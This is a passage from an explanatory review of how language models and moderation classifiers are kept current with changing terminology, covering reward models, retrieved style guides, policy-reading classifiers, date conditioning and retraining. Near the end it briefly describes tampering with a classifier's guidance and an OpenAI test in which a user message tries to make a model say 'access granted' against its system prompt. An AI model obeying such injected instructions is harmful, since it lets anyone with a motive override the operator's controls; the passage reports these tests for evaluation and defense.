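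This preference for common words may come from the language model underlying the reward model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models based on Llama and Gemma on the same comparisons. The Llama versions still gave relatively higher scores to words about achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma versions to words about relationships, such as "friends". Reducing the difference substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Two reward models from other developers, trained with a different method, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons. These tests suggest that new ratings may not fully update a reward model built on an old language model, though they didn't involve outdated terms.

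Other researchers have varied who a text is about, or who seems to be speaking. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) had a recent reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, score the same answer under two versions of a question. The answer tended to score higher when the question described someone as white or male. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) tests for a similar effect by putting "I am a woman" or "I am a man" in front of the same answer. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) covers a much longer list of groups, including "autistic people", "people with cerebral palsy" and both "Black" and "African American". All three papers concern how reward models treat different groups, not whether the models keep up with changes in a group's accepted name.

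No published study appears to have tested a reward model on a change in terminology with a known date. Researchers could easily run such a test. They could write a few hundred answers about irregular periods, make two copies of each that differ only in "PCOS" or "PMOS", and compare the scores a reward model gives them. They could then do the same with two reward models built on the same language model, one from ratings collected before PCOS was renamed PMOS on May 12, 2026, and one from ratings collected well after. If the old name's advantage were smaller in the second model, the newer ratings would be the likely reason.

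The test would need control words. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) shows that rewording an answer without changing its meaning can reverse a reward model's preference. Researchers should also swap pairs of synonyms whose acceptability hasn't changed, including some in which one word is about as rare as "PMOS". If the older reward model lowered its scores just as much for those rare words, its low score for "PMOS" would reflect unfamiliarity with the word rather than outdated ratings.

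## Can looking up current guidance keep a model up to date?

A language model that reads the current style guide before each response can follow a norm that changed last week, without new ratings or retraining. This works to some extent. When Wang and colleagues added language guidance to their prompts, the share of chatbot answers with stigmatizing addiction terms fell from 35.4% to 6.3%. But the researchers had picked the right guidance for the models. A system in public use has to find the right guidance for each request, then apply it to cases that the guide's editors may not have foreseen.

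### Three ways to supply guidance

The simplest way to give a model current guidance is to paste a style guide into the system prompt. The model then reads the whole guide before every request, even one that involves none of the guide's terms. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) point out in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that prompts come in layers, and that the model developer's instructions outrank those of a business using the model. A hospital that adds its own style guide is adding to instructions that may already include conflicting ones.

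Retrieval supplies only the relevant parts of a guide:

1. Someone splits the guide into entries, and an embedding model turns each entry into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. When a request arrives, the embedding model does the same to the request.
3. The system picks the few entries whose numbers are closest to those of the request.
4. It copies these entries into the prompt, and the language model answers.

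A question about PCOS should bring up the entry on its new name, PMOS, and leave out the entries on addiction.

The third way uses a separate classifier that reads a written policy each time it judges a text. OpenAI released two such models, both called gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025. The Mozilla.ai documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a typical setup, in which the policy is the system message and the model reasons about the text, then ends its reply with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". A developer could run a chatbot's drafts through such a classifier and catch an outdated term before the user sees it.

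### Five methods on 77,000 clinical notes

*Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* (Sethi, Caskey and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these methods on the same task. It used 77,104 notes that intensive care staff at a Boston hospital wrote between 2001 and 2012. Half of the notes used addiction terms in a way that is stigmatizing under NIDA's guidance. Another 4,089 used a listed term acceptably, such as to describe a "junky" cough or to quote a patient's own words.

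The researchers tested five methods on 11,586 notes that they had kept out of training. Four of the methods used Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. "Hard notes" are those containing a listed term, so that only the context shows whether it is stigmatizing:

| Method | Macro F1, all notes | Macro F1, hard notes | Seconds per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on labeled notes | 0.97 | 0.90 | 4.8 |
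| Whole guide in the prompt | 0.89 | 0.69 | 3.4 |
| Retrieved guide entries | about 0.89 | below 0.69 | 46.5 |
| No guide | about 0.85 | below 0.69 | 1.6 |
| Keyword search | 0.68 | 0.34 | under 0.001 |

The guide helped only a little, because the model already recognized most stigmatizing notes without it. Retrieval took 14 times as long as putting the whole guide in the prompt and did no better. The two guides tested had only 14 and 30 entries, so there was little to gain from selecting the relevant ones. Retrieval makes more sense for a guide too long to fit in a prompt.

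Fine-tuning performed much better, but the comparison favored it. The researchers had found the stigmatizing notes by searching for NIDA's terms, and the fine-tuned model was trained on almost 54,000 notes labeled this way, so it could learn the quirks of the labeling as well as the norm. Its macro F1 also fell sharply, to 0.76, on 288,130 notes from another health system, where only 0.72% were labeled stigmatizing.

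The guide also stayed the same throughout the study. If NIDA added a term, the prompt would need one new line, while the fine-tuned model would need new labels and another six hours of training on eight graphics processors. Sethi and colleagues therefore consider the full guide more flexible, and fine-tuning more accurate for anyone prepared to retrain whenever the guidance changes.

### Does the verdict change when the policy does?

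*Classification is a RAG problem* (Willats, Pennington and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a hate speech detection system follows changes to its written policy. The system, built by the researchers' company, Contextual AI, retrieves passages from the policy and asks a language model whether a post violates them. The researchers added three groups to the policy's list of protected identities: Trump voters, homeless people and furries (fans of animal characters with human traits). On 1,380 test sentences about these groups, the system's F1 was 0.97. Google's Perspective API, whose policy users can't edit, scored 0.14 when restricted to attacks on identity.

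This doesn't show that the edit made the difference, because the researchers didn't report how their system treated the three groups before the edit. OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.92 without any edit, so some models evidently protect these groups anyway. Willats and colleagues' next experiment is more convincing. They removed one group at a time from the list, and the system then correctly allowed 97% to 99% of the sentences about that group, most of which were attacks it had been catching.

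The edits had side effects, though. The system caught 94% of attacks on Trump voters before the edits, but only 86% after furries were taken off the list and 85% after homeless people were taken off. The researchers suspect that overlapping wording in the policy caused the drops. This is a good reason to retest the other entries in a style guide after editing one.

Meta's *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) retrieves examples instead of rules. It uses a library of prompts labeled safe or unsafe. For each new prompt, it fetches the two most similar examples of each kind and passes them to a fine-tuned classifier. New examples take effect within minutes or hours, while retraining usually takes days or weeks.

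To test whether the classifier followed its library, Chen and colleagues swapped all the library's safe and unsafe labels. The classifier reversed its verdicts on 99.5% of safe prompts but only 12.3% of unsafe ones, which they attribute to the safety training of the underlying Llama 3 model. Asking a classifier to call plainly harmful prompts safe is much stranger than asking it to accept a reclaimed slur, so 12.3% is probably too low an estimate for reclaimed slurs. Still, the result suggests that a library can more easily teach a classifier to reject a newly offensive word than to accept one that has become acceptable.

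Longer policies are harder to follow. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which models judged each text under several policies at once, and only a fully correct set of verdicts counted. The larger model succeeded 46.3% of the time, and the much bigger GPT-5 43.2%. Under this strict scoring, a model that judged each of five policies correctly about 86% of the time would score about 46% if its errors were independent.

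*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) used an equally strict test on newer models. Its policies average about 20 rules, and a model has to name exactly the rules that a conversation breaks. GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 systems tested, did this in 54.0% of cases when each rule stood alone, 35.3% when rules had exceptions and conditions, and 12.9% when the policy used invented concepts that no model could know from training. If a policy has 20 rules and errors are independent, these scores correspond to about 97%, 95% and 90% accuracy per rule. A renamed illness is far more familiar than an invented concept, so a style guide should be easier to follow than the scores for invented concepts suggest.

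The wording of a policy matters as well as its content. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, gave GPT-4o-mini the same moderation policy in different styles and had it judge 2,115 playlist requests from a music service. Bullet points and sections worked best, and wordy prose worst. A version with altered punctuation and one with shorter sentences were both 79% accurate, but they produced different verdicts on some requests. An editor who only tidies up a style guide can therefore change what a model does. Palla and colleagues recommend keeping a "prompt genealogy", a record of every change to a prompt and the reason for it.

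Some classifiers hardly respond to a new policy. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested models on posts from the social network Bluesky. Meta's Llama Guard, a safety classifier, scored an F1 of 0.14, well below the 0.44 of the general model it was built on, and giving it Bluesky's full policy didn't close the gap. Gemini 3.5 reached 0.60 with the full policy, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation. These figures are rough, since only 27 of the 1,000 randomly chosen posts broke the rules.

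Developers are still building both classifiers that learn a policy in training and classifiers that read one when they judge a text. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) describes a classifier of the first kind and compares it with policy-reading models such as Mistral's Shieldstral. A built-in policy saves reading time, but it becomes outdated as the model gets older. For images, *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests whether a model can follow a changed policy by checking whether its verdict on the same image flips when only the policy changes.

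### A word the model has no reason to check

A model that searches for guidance only when it is unsure can miss that a term has become outdated. Suppose a frozen model learned "PCOS" from thousands of medical articles, all published before the name changed. Nothing in its weights indicates that the name is in doubt, so nothing prompts it to search. The more often a model has seen an old term in respectable sources, the more confident it will be in that term, and the less likely it is to check.

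If a user writes a new name such as "PMOS", however, the unfamiliar word is a sign that the model should search. Searching when unsure should therefore work fairly well for users who already know the new name, but badly for those who don't.

We can compare the strategies with a simple formula. Suppose that N requests involve a term whose standing has changed. Let s be the chance that the system consults the guidance on such a request, and a the chance that the model then applies it correctly. The number of missed cases is

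missed = N × (1 − s × a)

Always supplying the guide makes s, the share of cases in which the model sees it, equal to 1. The model then misses only when it reads the guidance but doesn't apply it. If the model searches only when unsure, s may be very small, in which case even a perfect guide won't help much.

A third strategy is to have a separate program, rather than the model, decide when to look up guidance. This simple program compares every draft answer with a list of terms whose standing has changed. If it finds a match, the model gets the guidance and revises the draft. The check doesn't depend on why a word is on the list, and an editor can add a word in seconds.

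The table below compares the three for 100,000 requests, of which 1,000 involve a changed term. It assumes that a is 0.8, that an unsure model searches on 5% of all requests but only 10% of the affected ones, and that the word list matches 5% of drafts, including 95% of the affected ones. The times come from Sethi and colleagues' experiment, where reading the guide added 1.8 seconds to each note and retrieval added about 45:

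| Strategy | Added computing time | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Guide in every prompt | 50 hours | 200 |
| Search when unsure | 62 hours | 920 |
| Word list, then guide | 2.5 hours, plus rewriting | 240 |

The percentages are invented, and Sethi and colleagues' retrieval was unusually slow. A search that took one second would cut the time in the middle row to under an hour and a half. But the model would still miss 920 cases, because faster searching doesn't make a confident model search more often. No published experiment seems to measure s for terms whose acceptability has changed. Researchers could easily run one by giving a model a search tool, asking it questions that call for such terms, and counting how often it uses the tool.

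Including guidance in every prompt need not be slow or expensive. In Majumdar and colleagues' tests, lengthening the policy in the prompt from 242 words to the full 3,014 slowed the open model Gemma 4 from about 61 posts a minute to 49. The difference was larger for commercial models because they charge by the amount of text. Judging all 4,000 posts with Gemini cost between $26 and $49, depending on how much of the policy the prompt contained. This approach works for a guide of a few pages, but a guide to every contested term in every language would be too long to include each time.

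OpenAI uses something like the third strategy for moderation. Its policy-reading models are slow, so smaller, faster classifiers select the texts for them to examine. But a small classifier can be out of date too. If it learned that a word was harmless, posts containing that word may never reach the policy-reading model. Selecting texts with a word list that people edit avoids this, though lists also go out of date. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) warns that outdated lists miss new insults and flag harmless text, but false flags do less damage when a match only sends the text for further review.

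Someone still has to notice that a word belongs on the list. *Explain the Flag* (2026) describes a glossary built from Wiktionary's pages on offensive terms, which volunteers keep revising. *LiSA* (2026) instead proposes that users report wrong verdicts, and the system periodically turns these reports into stored rules that a fixed classifier consults. The reports can reveal changes that the model had not learned and its developer had not noticed, but only after the system has made a mistake and a user has recognized and reported it.

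Neumann and colleagues doubt that any of this can replace discussion among the people concerned. They argue that a model's decisions reflect "a warped mirror of past language", and that AI should only help people decide what a community accepts. That seems right for deciding what the norm is, but updating a model once people have decided is a much more mechanical task.

### When guidance conflicts with habit

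A model can still follow its training when given the right guidance. In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) had two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, decide whether to remove each of 500 posts from a hate speech collection. The models judged the posts first without a policy, then under one that was looser or stricter than their default behavior. Depending on the model and the direction, the policy reversed between 48% and 73% of the earlier verdicts that the researchers counted as conflicting with it.

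These figures overstate how much the models resisted the looser policy. When Barreto and colleagues tested that policy, they included every post that a model had originally removed, even explicit dehumanization, which the looser policy also bans. A model that kept removing such posts was following the policy, but the study counted this as resistance.

A fairer test looks only at posts labeled offensive but not hateful, where the two policies require opposite verdicts. When the looser policy allowed these posts, Llama reversed 67% of its removals and Mistral 82%. When the stricter policy banned them, Llama reversed 88% of its approvals and Mistral 100%, though fewer than 40 posts were involved. Like Class-RAG, these models seem to follow guidance more often when it bans something than when it allows it. Guidance will therefore probably work better for a word that has become offensive than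 for a slur that its targets have reclaimed.

The study's results also make fine-tuning on the new policy look worse than it is. Under the stricter policy, Llama's share of reversed verdicts fell from 48% to 21% after fine-tuning. But almost all of the unreversed verdicts were on harmless posts, which the training examples had correctly taught the model to leave alone.

The best way to keep a model from relying on habit is to train it to follow the policy it is given. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, trained a classifier with 9 billion weights on texts that each appear several times under contradictory policies. The same post might violate a strict hate speech policy and comply with a narrow one, so the model has to read the policy, because a general sense of what is hateful will often lead it to the wrong answer. On hate speech policies kept out of training, the classifier's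 F1 was 0.91, compared with 0.87 for GPT-4o, a far larger model from 2024. The classifier takes less than a fifth of a second per text.

The test used variations on the policies in the training data, so it doesn't show how the model would handle an unfamiliar kind of rule. The method also needs policies so clear that different readers reach nearly the same verdicts. Norms on reclaimed words are rarely that clear. The annotators who judged posts containing slurs against Black people, for example, agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

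### Old pages, rival guides and tampering

Retrieval picks the entries most similar to the request, regardless of their date. A question about "PCOS" is more similar to a 2015 article that uses the name throughout than to a 2026 article that mentions it once and then writes "PMOS". Older pages also greatly outnumber newer ones on the open web. The systems built by Sethi and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues rank entries only by similarity. This did no harm in their experiments because the researchers had chosen what went into the collection.

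The remedy is to control which documents the model searches. A developer can delete each old edition of a guide when a new one comes out. The developer can also file the new entry under the old name, as the World Health Organization did when it kept "monkeypox" searchable after renaming the disease. Favoring recent pages is riskier, because a careless blog post from last week would outrank a sound guideline from last year.

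If the collection holds conflicting guides, the model's answer can depend on which one the search returns, unless the developer has specified which takes precedence. Models can also disagree about how to apply a single guide. When Majumdar and colleagues asked two models to cite the rules behind their verdicts on Bluesky posts, the models often disagreed about rudeness. One tended to cite the definition of rude content, and the other tended to cite the exceptions to it.

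Anyone who can alter the guidance can alter the model's behavior. In Class-RAG, relabeling the library was enough to make the classifier reject nearly every safe prompt, and a malicious editor could do the same on purpose. Anyone can edit Wiktionary, and a campaign of false user reports could mislead a system like the one in *LiSA*. That risk is one reason *LiSA* applies broad rules only when they have enough support. For a style guide, it is probably safest to keep an approved copy and have a person check each change before it reaches the model.

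The text under review can also contain instructions meant to deceive the model. In one of OpenAI's tests, a user's message tried to make the model say "access granted" against its system prompt. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model resisted 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%. Both did somewhat worse than the general models they came from. OpenAI ran this test in a chat setting, for which it doesn't recommend these models, so the rates may differ when the models classify texts. Still, the rates are too low to justify letting such a model act unsupervised on texts from people with a reason to cheat.

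### Quotations and people's names for themselves

A model with a list of discouraged words may apply it where it shouldn't. Sethi and colleagues give the example of a note that quotes a patient as feeling "stinking drunk". Replacing the quoted words would falsify the record. Similarly, a member of Alcoholics Anonymous who writes "I'm an alcoholic" doesn't need correcting.

With the guide in its prompt, Llama 3 flagged 186 test notes that were labeled non-stigmatizing, twice as many as after fine-tuning. An addiction specialist reviewed the model's explanations and found that in 152 cases it was too sensitive or had flagged something unrelated to substance use. In another 22, the original label was wrong. Most of the model's errors seem to have been stigmatizing notes that it missed, because a macro F1 of 0.89 on so many notes implies more than a thousand errors.

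Writing the exceptions into the guide can help. Majumdar and colleagues found that detailed rules, including exceptions, roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and brought the models closer to human judgment. But exceptions are harder to apply than simple rules, as GPT-5.5's drop from 54.0% to 35.3% in *SafePyramid* shows. Training on more examples of acceptable uses should also help. Sethi and colleagues had only about 4,000 such examples and think their fine-tuned model would have benefited from more.

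The system's response to a discouraged word also matters. Sethi and colleagues suggest a tool that highlights the word in a draft and leaves the decision to the clinician. If the tool wrongly flags a word in a quotation, the clinician loses a few seconds. If a tool that rewrites notes automatically makes the same mistake, it changes the patient's quoted words, and the next doctor to read the note can't tell.

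## Does telling a model the date help?

A frozen model was trained on text from many years, so it has usually learned both the old and the new term for something. Dated conditioning is meant to make the model use the term that fits a given date, without supplying any new guidance.

Ordinary training teaches a model P(y | x), the probability of a missing or next word y given the surrounding text x. Dated training teaches P(y | x, t), where t is the date of the text. Suppose a fraction p(t) of writers used a term in year t. An undated model predicts best by giving the term its average probability over all years, and a dated model by giving it p(t).

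The simplest method puts the date in front of every training example. The first two examples below come from Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, and the last two are made up to show how the method would apply to terms:

| Training input | Words the model must fill in |
|---|---|
| year: 2012 Cristiano Ronaldo plays for ___. | Real Madrid |
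| year: 2019 Cristiano Ronaldo plays for ___. | Juventus FC |
| year: 2005 The school teaches children with ___. | mental retardation |
| year: 2015 The school teaches children with ___. | intellectual disability |

### Training with dates

Dhingra and colleagues trained versions of T5, a Google model with 737 million weights, on news articles from 2010 to 2018. They then tested the models on facts that change, such as who plays for a team or runs a city. The scores measure word overlap with the right answer, from 0 to 100:

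| Training method | Facts as of 2010–18 | Facts as of 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no dates | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| Nine models, one for each year | 28.5 | 21.8 |
| One model with year prefixes | 29.6 | 22.2 |

The gains are small, but they come from correcting a kind of error that can also affect declining terms. Asked who chaired the U.S. Federal Reserve in 2019, the undated model named Janet Yellen, who had held the job for much of the training period. The dated model named Jerome Powell, who took over in 2018. An undated model can similarly keep using a declining term because the term was common for most of the years covered by its training data.

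No version predicted facts that changed after 2018. The dated model did better on 2019–20 because it carried unchanged facts forward. It also learned something about which facts change, because its confidence fell fastest for facts that had changed before as the year in the prefix moved from 2019 to 2029. After an update of 10,000 further training steps on a mixture of old and new articles, it performed as well as a model trained from scratch for 300,000 steps.

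A date can also go inside the model. Language models use a mechanism called attention to decide how much each word should affect the interpretation of every other word. The standard formula is

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where the matrices Q, K and V are computed from the words and d is a fixed size. Rosin and Radinsky (2022), in *Temporal Attention for Language Models*, added a matrix T computed from the text's date:

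softmax(Q (TᵀT / ‖T‖) Kᵀ / √d) V

The same two words can then affect each other differently in a text from 1850 and one from 2000. Rosin and Radinsky used this to rank words by how much their meaning had changed between two periods. On 48 German words, their ranking had a correlation of 0.76 with the correct one, compared with 0.58 for a model that used date prefixes. On 37 English words, the correlations were 0.52 and 0.47.

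This is a test of word use, but of meaning rather than acceptability. "Plane" ranks high because it acquired a new sense.

These are old, small models. A newer design, *TiMoE* (2025), trains six models on two-year slices of text from 2013 to 2024. For a document from 2018, it combines only the models for periods up to that date, which keeps later usage out. *Keeping in Time* (2023) may come closest to an offensive-language classifier that is told the date. It adds date prefixes to the input of models that judge whether a text is positive or negative.

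### Setting a finished model to a chosen year

Few developers want to retrain a model from scratch with dates attached to the text. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) instead tried to shift a trained model's answers to a chosen year. They wrote 20,148 questions whose answers had changed at least four times between 2000 and 2023. The training data for Meta's LLaMA2-70B ended in September 2022, but its answers best matched the facts of 2019.

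The model scored 17.2 out of 100 when graded against the 2022 answers. Adding "as of year 2022, the answer is" and five sample answers to each question raised the score to 27.4. Fine-tuning on 5,000 questions with their 2022 answers raised it to 27.9, without any mention of a date in the training or test questions. The model evidently contained many newer facts that its default answers didn't reflect.

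Fine-tuning on an older collection of ordinary questions shifted the model's answers towards 2017, even though the tuning wasn't meant to target a year. A developer who tunes a chatbot on old conversations might therefore make its vocabulary older too, though Zhao and colleagues tested only facts.

Word choice may be harder to change than facts. In the study of verb tenses by van Adrichem and colleagues, a small model was given a year in the system prompt. In 94.6% of cases, this changed the year it gave when asked, but the year implied by its verbs matched the stated year in only 1.7%. The best verb figure among other recent models was 53.3%. These figures are low partly because the stated years ran from 1900 to 2250. With 2029 in the prompt, the small model's verbs moved to 2029, but with 2017 they stayed at 2020, so a model can name the right year and still write as if it were another.

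### Today's date in the prompt

Many chatbots already receive the date. Software called a chat template puts each conversation into a standard format before the model reads it. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) examines six models whose templates all insert a date and the model's knowledge cutoff. Five of the templates get the date from the computer's clock. *Dating the Model* (2026) reports that some companies that host models add the date without telling the user.

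Researchers who measure drift by questioning the same frozen model in January and again in June need to hold the hidden date constant. Otherwise it will change along with the norms, and they may mistake its effect for drift.

The best evidence on whether models use a date they know comes from Vietnam. On July 1, 2025, the country reduced its 63 provinces to 34, abolished its districts, and merged, renamed or divided almost all of its communes and urban wards. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models on the new names. At least 20 had learned about the reform, in that they usually gave the right new province when a question mentioned it. But when a question gave an old address without mentioning the reform, 14 of those 20 answered with only the new province at most 11% of the time.

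Where the date appeared made a large difference. The table shows how often models that knew about the reform gave only the old province:

| Date supplied | Step-by-step reasoning | Answers with only the old province |
|---|---|---|
| None | On or off | 78–100% |
| Today's date in the system prompt | Off | 68–100% for 10 of 12 models |
| Today's date in an earlier message or from a tool | Off | 69–99% |
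| "As of" a month and year, in the question | Off | 10–86% for seven of eight models |
| "As of" a month and year, in the question | On | 0% for seven of eight models |

Phan and Nguyen suggest that a date in the system prompt only establishes when "now" is, while a date in the question specifies which period the answer should cover. If so, asking "What is this condition called, as of December 2026?" should work better for terms than putting today's date in the system prompt.

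*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) found a similar pattern in four open models. When a model had learned a newer fact but defaulted to the older one, putting a date in front of the question recovered the newer fact 61% to 81% of the time.

The wording of a question can also suggest a period. When Phan and Nguyen asked about places by their current names, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 usually gave the new province first. When the questions used old addresses, the models mostly answered with the old provinces. A user who writes an outdated name for a condition may likewise get an answer in the vocabulary of the time when that name was current, even if the model has learned the new one.

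Telling the models the date also led Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 to wrongly name a neighboring province for places that the reform hadn't affected, and their accuracy on those places fell by about 20 percentage points. A chatbot told to consider the date might similarly start avoiding words that are still acceptable.

The Vietnamese test covers official names, so it is similar to a case where a disease is renamed. It is less informative about words that people gradually come to dislike, because no law sets the correct term for those.

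### A declining term and a renamed one

Telling a model the date should help most with a term that declined while the training text was being written. In the grant abstracts on addiction, the share containing a discouraged term fell from 53.8% in 2013 to 25.5% in 2023. A model trained without dates on the same number of abstracts from each year would learn an average of about 37%. A model trained with dates and then given "year: 2023" could match the 2023 figure instead. This would remove the part of the lag that comes from averaging over old text.

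In practice, telling a model the date would probably remove fewer discouraged terms. Training data covers the most recent years thinly when training ends, which may be why Zhao and colleagues found LLaMA2 easier to set to 2019 than to 2022. Even a model that matched 2023 usage perfectly would use discouraged terms in a quarter of the abstracts. A date steers the model toward how people wrote at the time, which can fall well short of official guidance.

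Telling a model the date doesn't help when a term was renamed after its training cutoff. PCOS became PMOS (polyendocrine metabolic ovarian syndrome) in May 2026, and a model whose training text ends in February 2026 can't produce the new name just because a prompt says it is December. Phan and Nguyen's results support this. Models that didn't know about the reform almost never produced the new province when given a date. Mentioning the reform raised one model, MiniMax-M3, from 0% to 43%, apparently because it guessed a likely neighboring province, but a model couldn't guess the new name for PCOS that way.

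At most, the date can make the model add a warning or run a search. To do this sensibly, the model has to compare the date with its own training cutoff, which models have often gotten wrong. In *LLMLagBench* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 put its cutoff at April 2024, nine months before the date its developer gave, and Claude 3 Opus was off by about two years. Including the cutoff in the prompt, as the six chat templates do, should fix this.

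A harder problem is that a model can't work out which word to doubt from the time since its training cutoff. Suppose that one in 500 names of medical conditions changes each year. Ten months after its cutoff, a model should give any particular name a 0.17% chance of being out of date. It could therefore reasonably write "PCOS" without checking, even though that name is out of date. If it put a warning on every medical name, the warnings would be correct only 0.17% of the time, and users would soon ignore them.

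A model could do better by learning what kinds of names tend to change, much as the model Dhingra and colleagues trained on dated text became less sure of facts that had changed before. Names for stigmatized conditions change more often than names for bones, so searching for the current name would help more often with those conditions. Current models may not even check the date unprompted. When Phan and Nguyen offered six models a tool for looking up today's date, with reasoning off, five never used it. The sixth used it for 29% of the questions and still answered with the old province every time.

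### Extending a trend

If a model has learned how usage changed from year to year, a developer might try to extend those changes to years after its training data ends. One method uses "time vectors", which record how a model's weights change when it is fine-tuned on text from a particular period. Earlier research found that blending the vectors for two periods gives a usable model for the time between them. *Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval* (2026) extends the method to future periods, for models that search for documents.

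For a word in steady decline, extending the trend may do little harm. Discouraged addiction terms fell by about 11% a year from 2017 to 2021. At that rate, their share would have been roughly 22% in 2023, not far below the actual 25.5%.

When a trend reverses, though, extrapolating from it makes things worse. The share of "autistic person" in books fell for years and then rose again. A model that had extended the fall would have ended up further from current usage than a model that had made no adjustment. The earlier counts contained little sign of the reversal.

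Extending a trend also can't produce a name that nobody has coined yet. So for most terms, it seems safer for the model to keep the latest usage it has learned and look up anything newer.

### Writing and judging by the norms of the past

Historians, novelists and archivists may want a model to follow the usage of an earlier period. They might need a letter in the style of 1890, or a judgment of whether a word was rude when somebody wrote it.

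The simplest approach is to tell a current model to ignore everything after a certain year. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested this on facts and, unusually, on 303 words that were new or had changed in meaning. With a cutoff of about 2010, for example, a model should define "TikTok" as the sound of a clock. The instruction worked for about 82.5% of the facts and 70% of the words. The 70% overstates success, because an answer passed if it moved at all towards the older meaning, and a random change would do that about half the time.

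Better prompts have helped models more with facts than with word meanings. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models restate their imaginary cutoff and then recall relevant facts from before it. On questions about the indirect effects of later events, such as when the Tokyo Olympics would take place if nobody knew about COVID-19, this raised Llama 3.3 70B's success rate from 39% to 59%. On word meanings, the rate rose from 68.5% to 68.8%.

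Getting a model to write like someone from the past is harder still. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that showing a modern model samples of old prose didn't make it write in a period style. Fine-tuning made the output convincing enough to fool an automated judge, but human readers could still tell it from real period prose.

Underwood, Qiu and colleagues built a larger test in *Chronologic* (2026), using 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930. In some of its 866 questions, a model has to fill in missing passages, and in others it has to write as, say, an American fashion writer of the 1870s. Models trained only on old text were best at giving high probability to what people had really written. On the missing passages, talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931, picked the authentic wording 39.5% of the time, while the much larger modern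 model Qwen 2.5 72B picked it 10.8% of the time. Commercial models did better at writing freely, but none was fully convincing.

A date alone, past or present, doesn't specify whose norms to follow. *Chronologic* includes a question about how important the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. A British government commission gave him much of the credit in 1882, but the Indian nationalist historian Baman Das Basu wrote in 1922 that Indians themselves had introduced it. Underwood and colleagues therefore tell the model who is writing as well as when. A test of old terms would need to do the same, since a word that a newspaper editor considered polite in 1900 might already have offended the people it described.

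Judging old text may be easier for models than producing it. Underwood and colleagues found that models with step-by-step reasoning could usually recognize their own failed answers as weak when shown better ones alongside. But models don't reliably recognize offensive words. When Franzese and colleagues asked Gemini models to pick them out as a linguist of the early 20th century would, the lists varied greatly between attempts.

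A model working with an old document often needs both the document's date and today's date. For example, an archivist cataloging the 1974 stamp captioned "Retarded Children Can Be Helped" could give the model both. The stamp's year would help the model recognize the caption as well-meant, and today's date would help it use "children with intellectual disabilities" in the catalog entry.

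## What does periodic retraining fix, and can it slow the norms themselves?

Further training can teach a model a name it has never seen, which a date in the prompt can't do. Developers can train a new model, train the existing one on newer text, tune it on new ratings, or edit a single association. They can also retrain only the classifier that screens the model's output.

| Update | Steps | Cost | Risk of forgetting |
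|---|---|---|---|
| Full pretraining | Collect and filter text, train new weights, tune | Highest | No old weights to overwrite, but any habit can change |
| Continued pretraining | Train the existing weights on newer text, tune again | Lower | High without some old text in the mix |
| New preference tuning | Collect new ratings, tune | Mostly the raters' time | Depends on how far tuning moves the model |
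| Model editing | Calculate a small change to one layer | Very low | Small for one edit, but edits add up |
| Retraining a classifier | Label recent posts, train | Labeling, plus some hours of computing | High if every post is recent |

### Training on newer text

*TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) contains the best comparison of full and continued pretraining. It uses 114 snapshots of the public web archive Common Crawl, from May 2013 to July 2024. The researchers trained continued models with 3 billion weights heavily on the first snapshot, then on each later one in order. They also trained seven models from scratch, with data cutoffs about two years apart, each on equal amounts of text from every snapshot up to its cutoff. Training all seven took 2.6 times as much computation as the best continued run.

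The table shows each method's perplexity, which rises as predictions get worse, relative to a model trained from scratch on all the snapshots:

| Training method | Text older than the model | Text from the same month | Text newer than the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued, new text only | 8.5% higher | 1% lower | 16% higher |
| Continued, half old text | about equal | 2% higher | 17% higher |
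| From scratch every two years | about equal | 4% higher | 18% higher |

A model that trains only on new text forgets how people used to write. Mixing old text into each update, called *replay*, prevents most of this forgetting. In the second row, the researchers also made the weight changes smaller with each update. None of the methods prepared a model for future text (last column), so drift starts again as soon as the updates stop.

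Replay is less useful where things change quickly. When Li and colleagues added replay and changed nothing else, perplexity fell by about 4% on answers to math questions. But it rose by about 3% on the manual for PyTorch, a programming tool released in 2016, about which the old text contained little useful information.

Old names for people pose a similar problem. Suppose that a term's share of usage falls by 8% a year for 11 years, as it did for stigmatizing addiction terms in grant abstracts, and that a model copies the proportions in its latest round of training. If that round used equal amounts of text from every snapshot, the model would end the period about 6 years behind current usage. If half the text were new and half were spread over the earlier snapshots, it would be 3.4 years behind. With only new text, it would in theory match current usage. Some forgetting therefore helps a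 model choose current words, but a model that forgot too much would misread older documents, such as a letter from 1974.

Even the newest snapshot contains old copies of pages. That may be why the models Li and colleagues trained sometimes predicted a given month's version of Wikipedia best only years after training on that month's snapshot.

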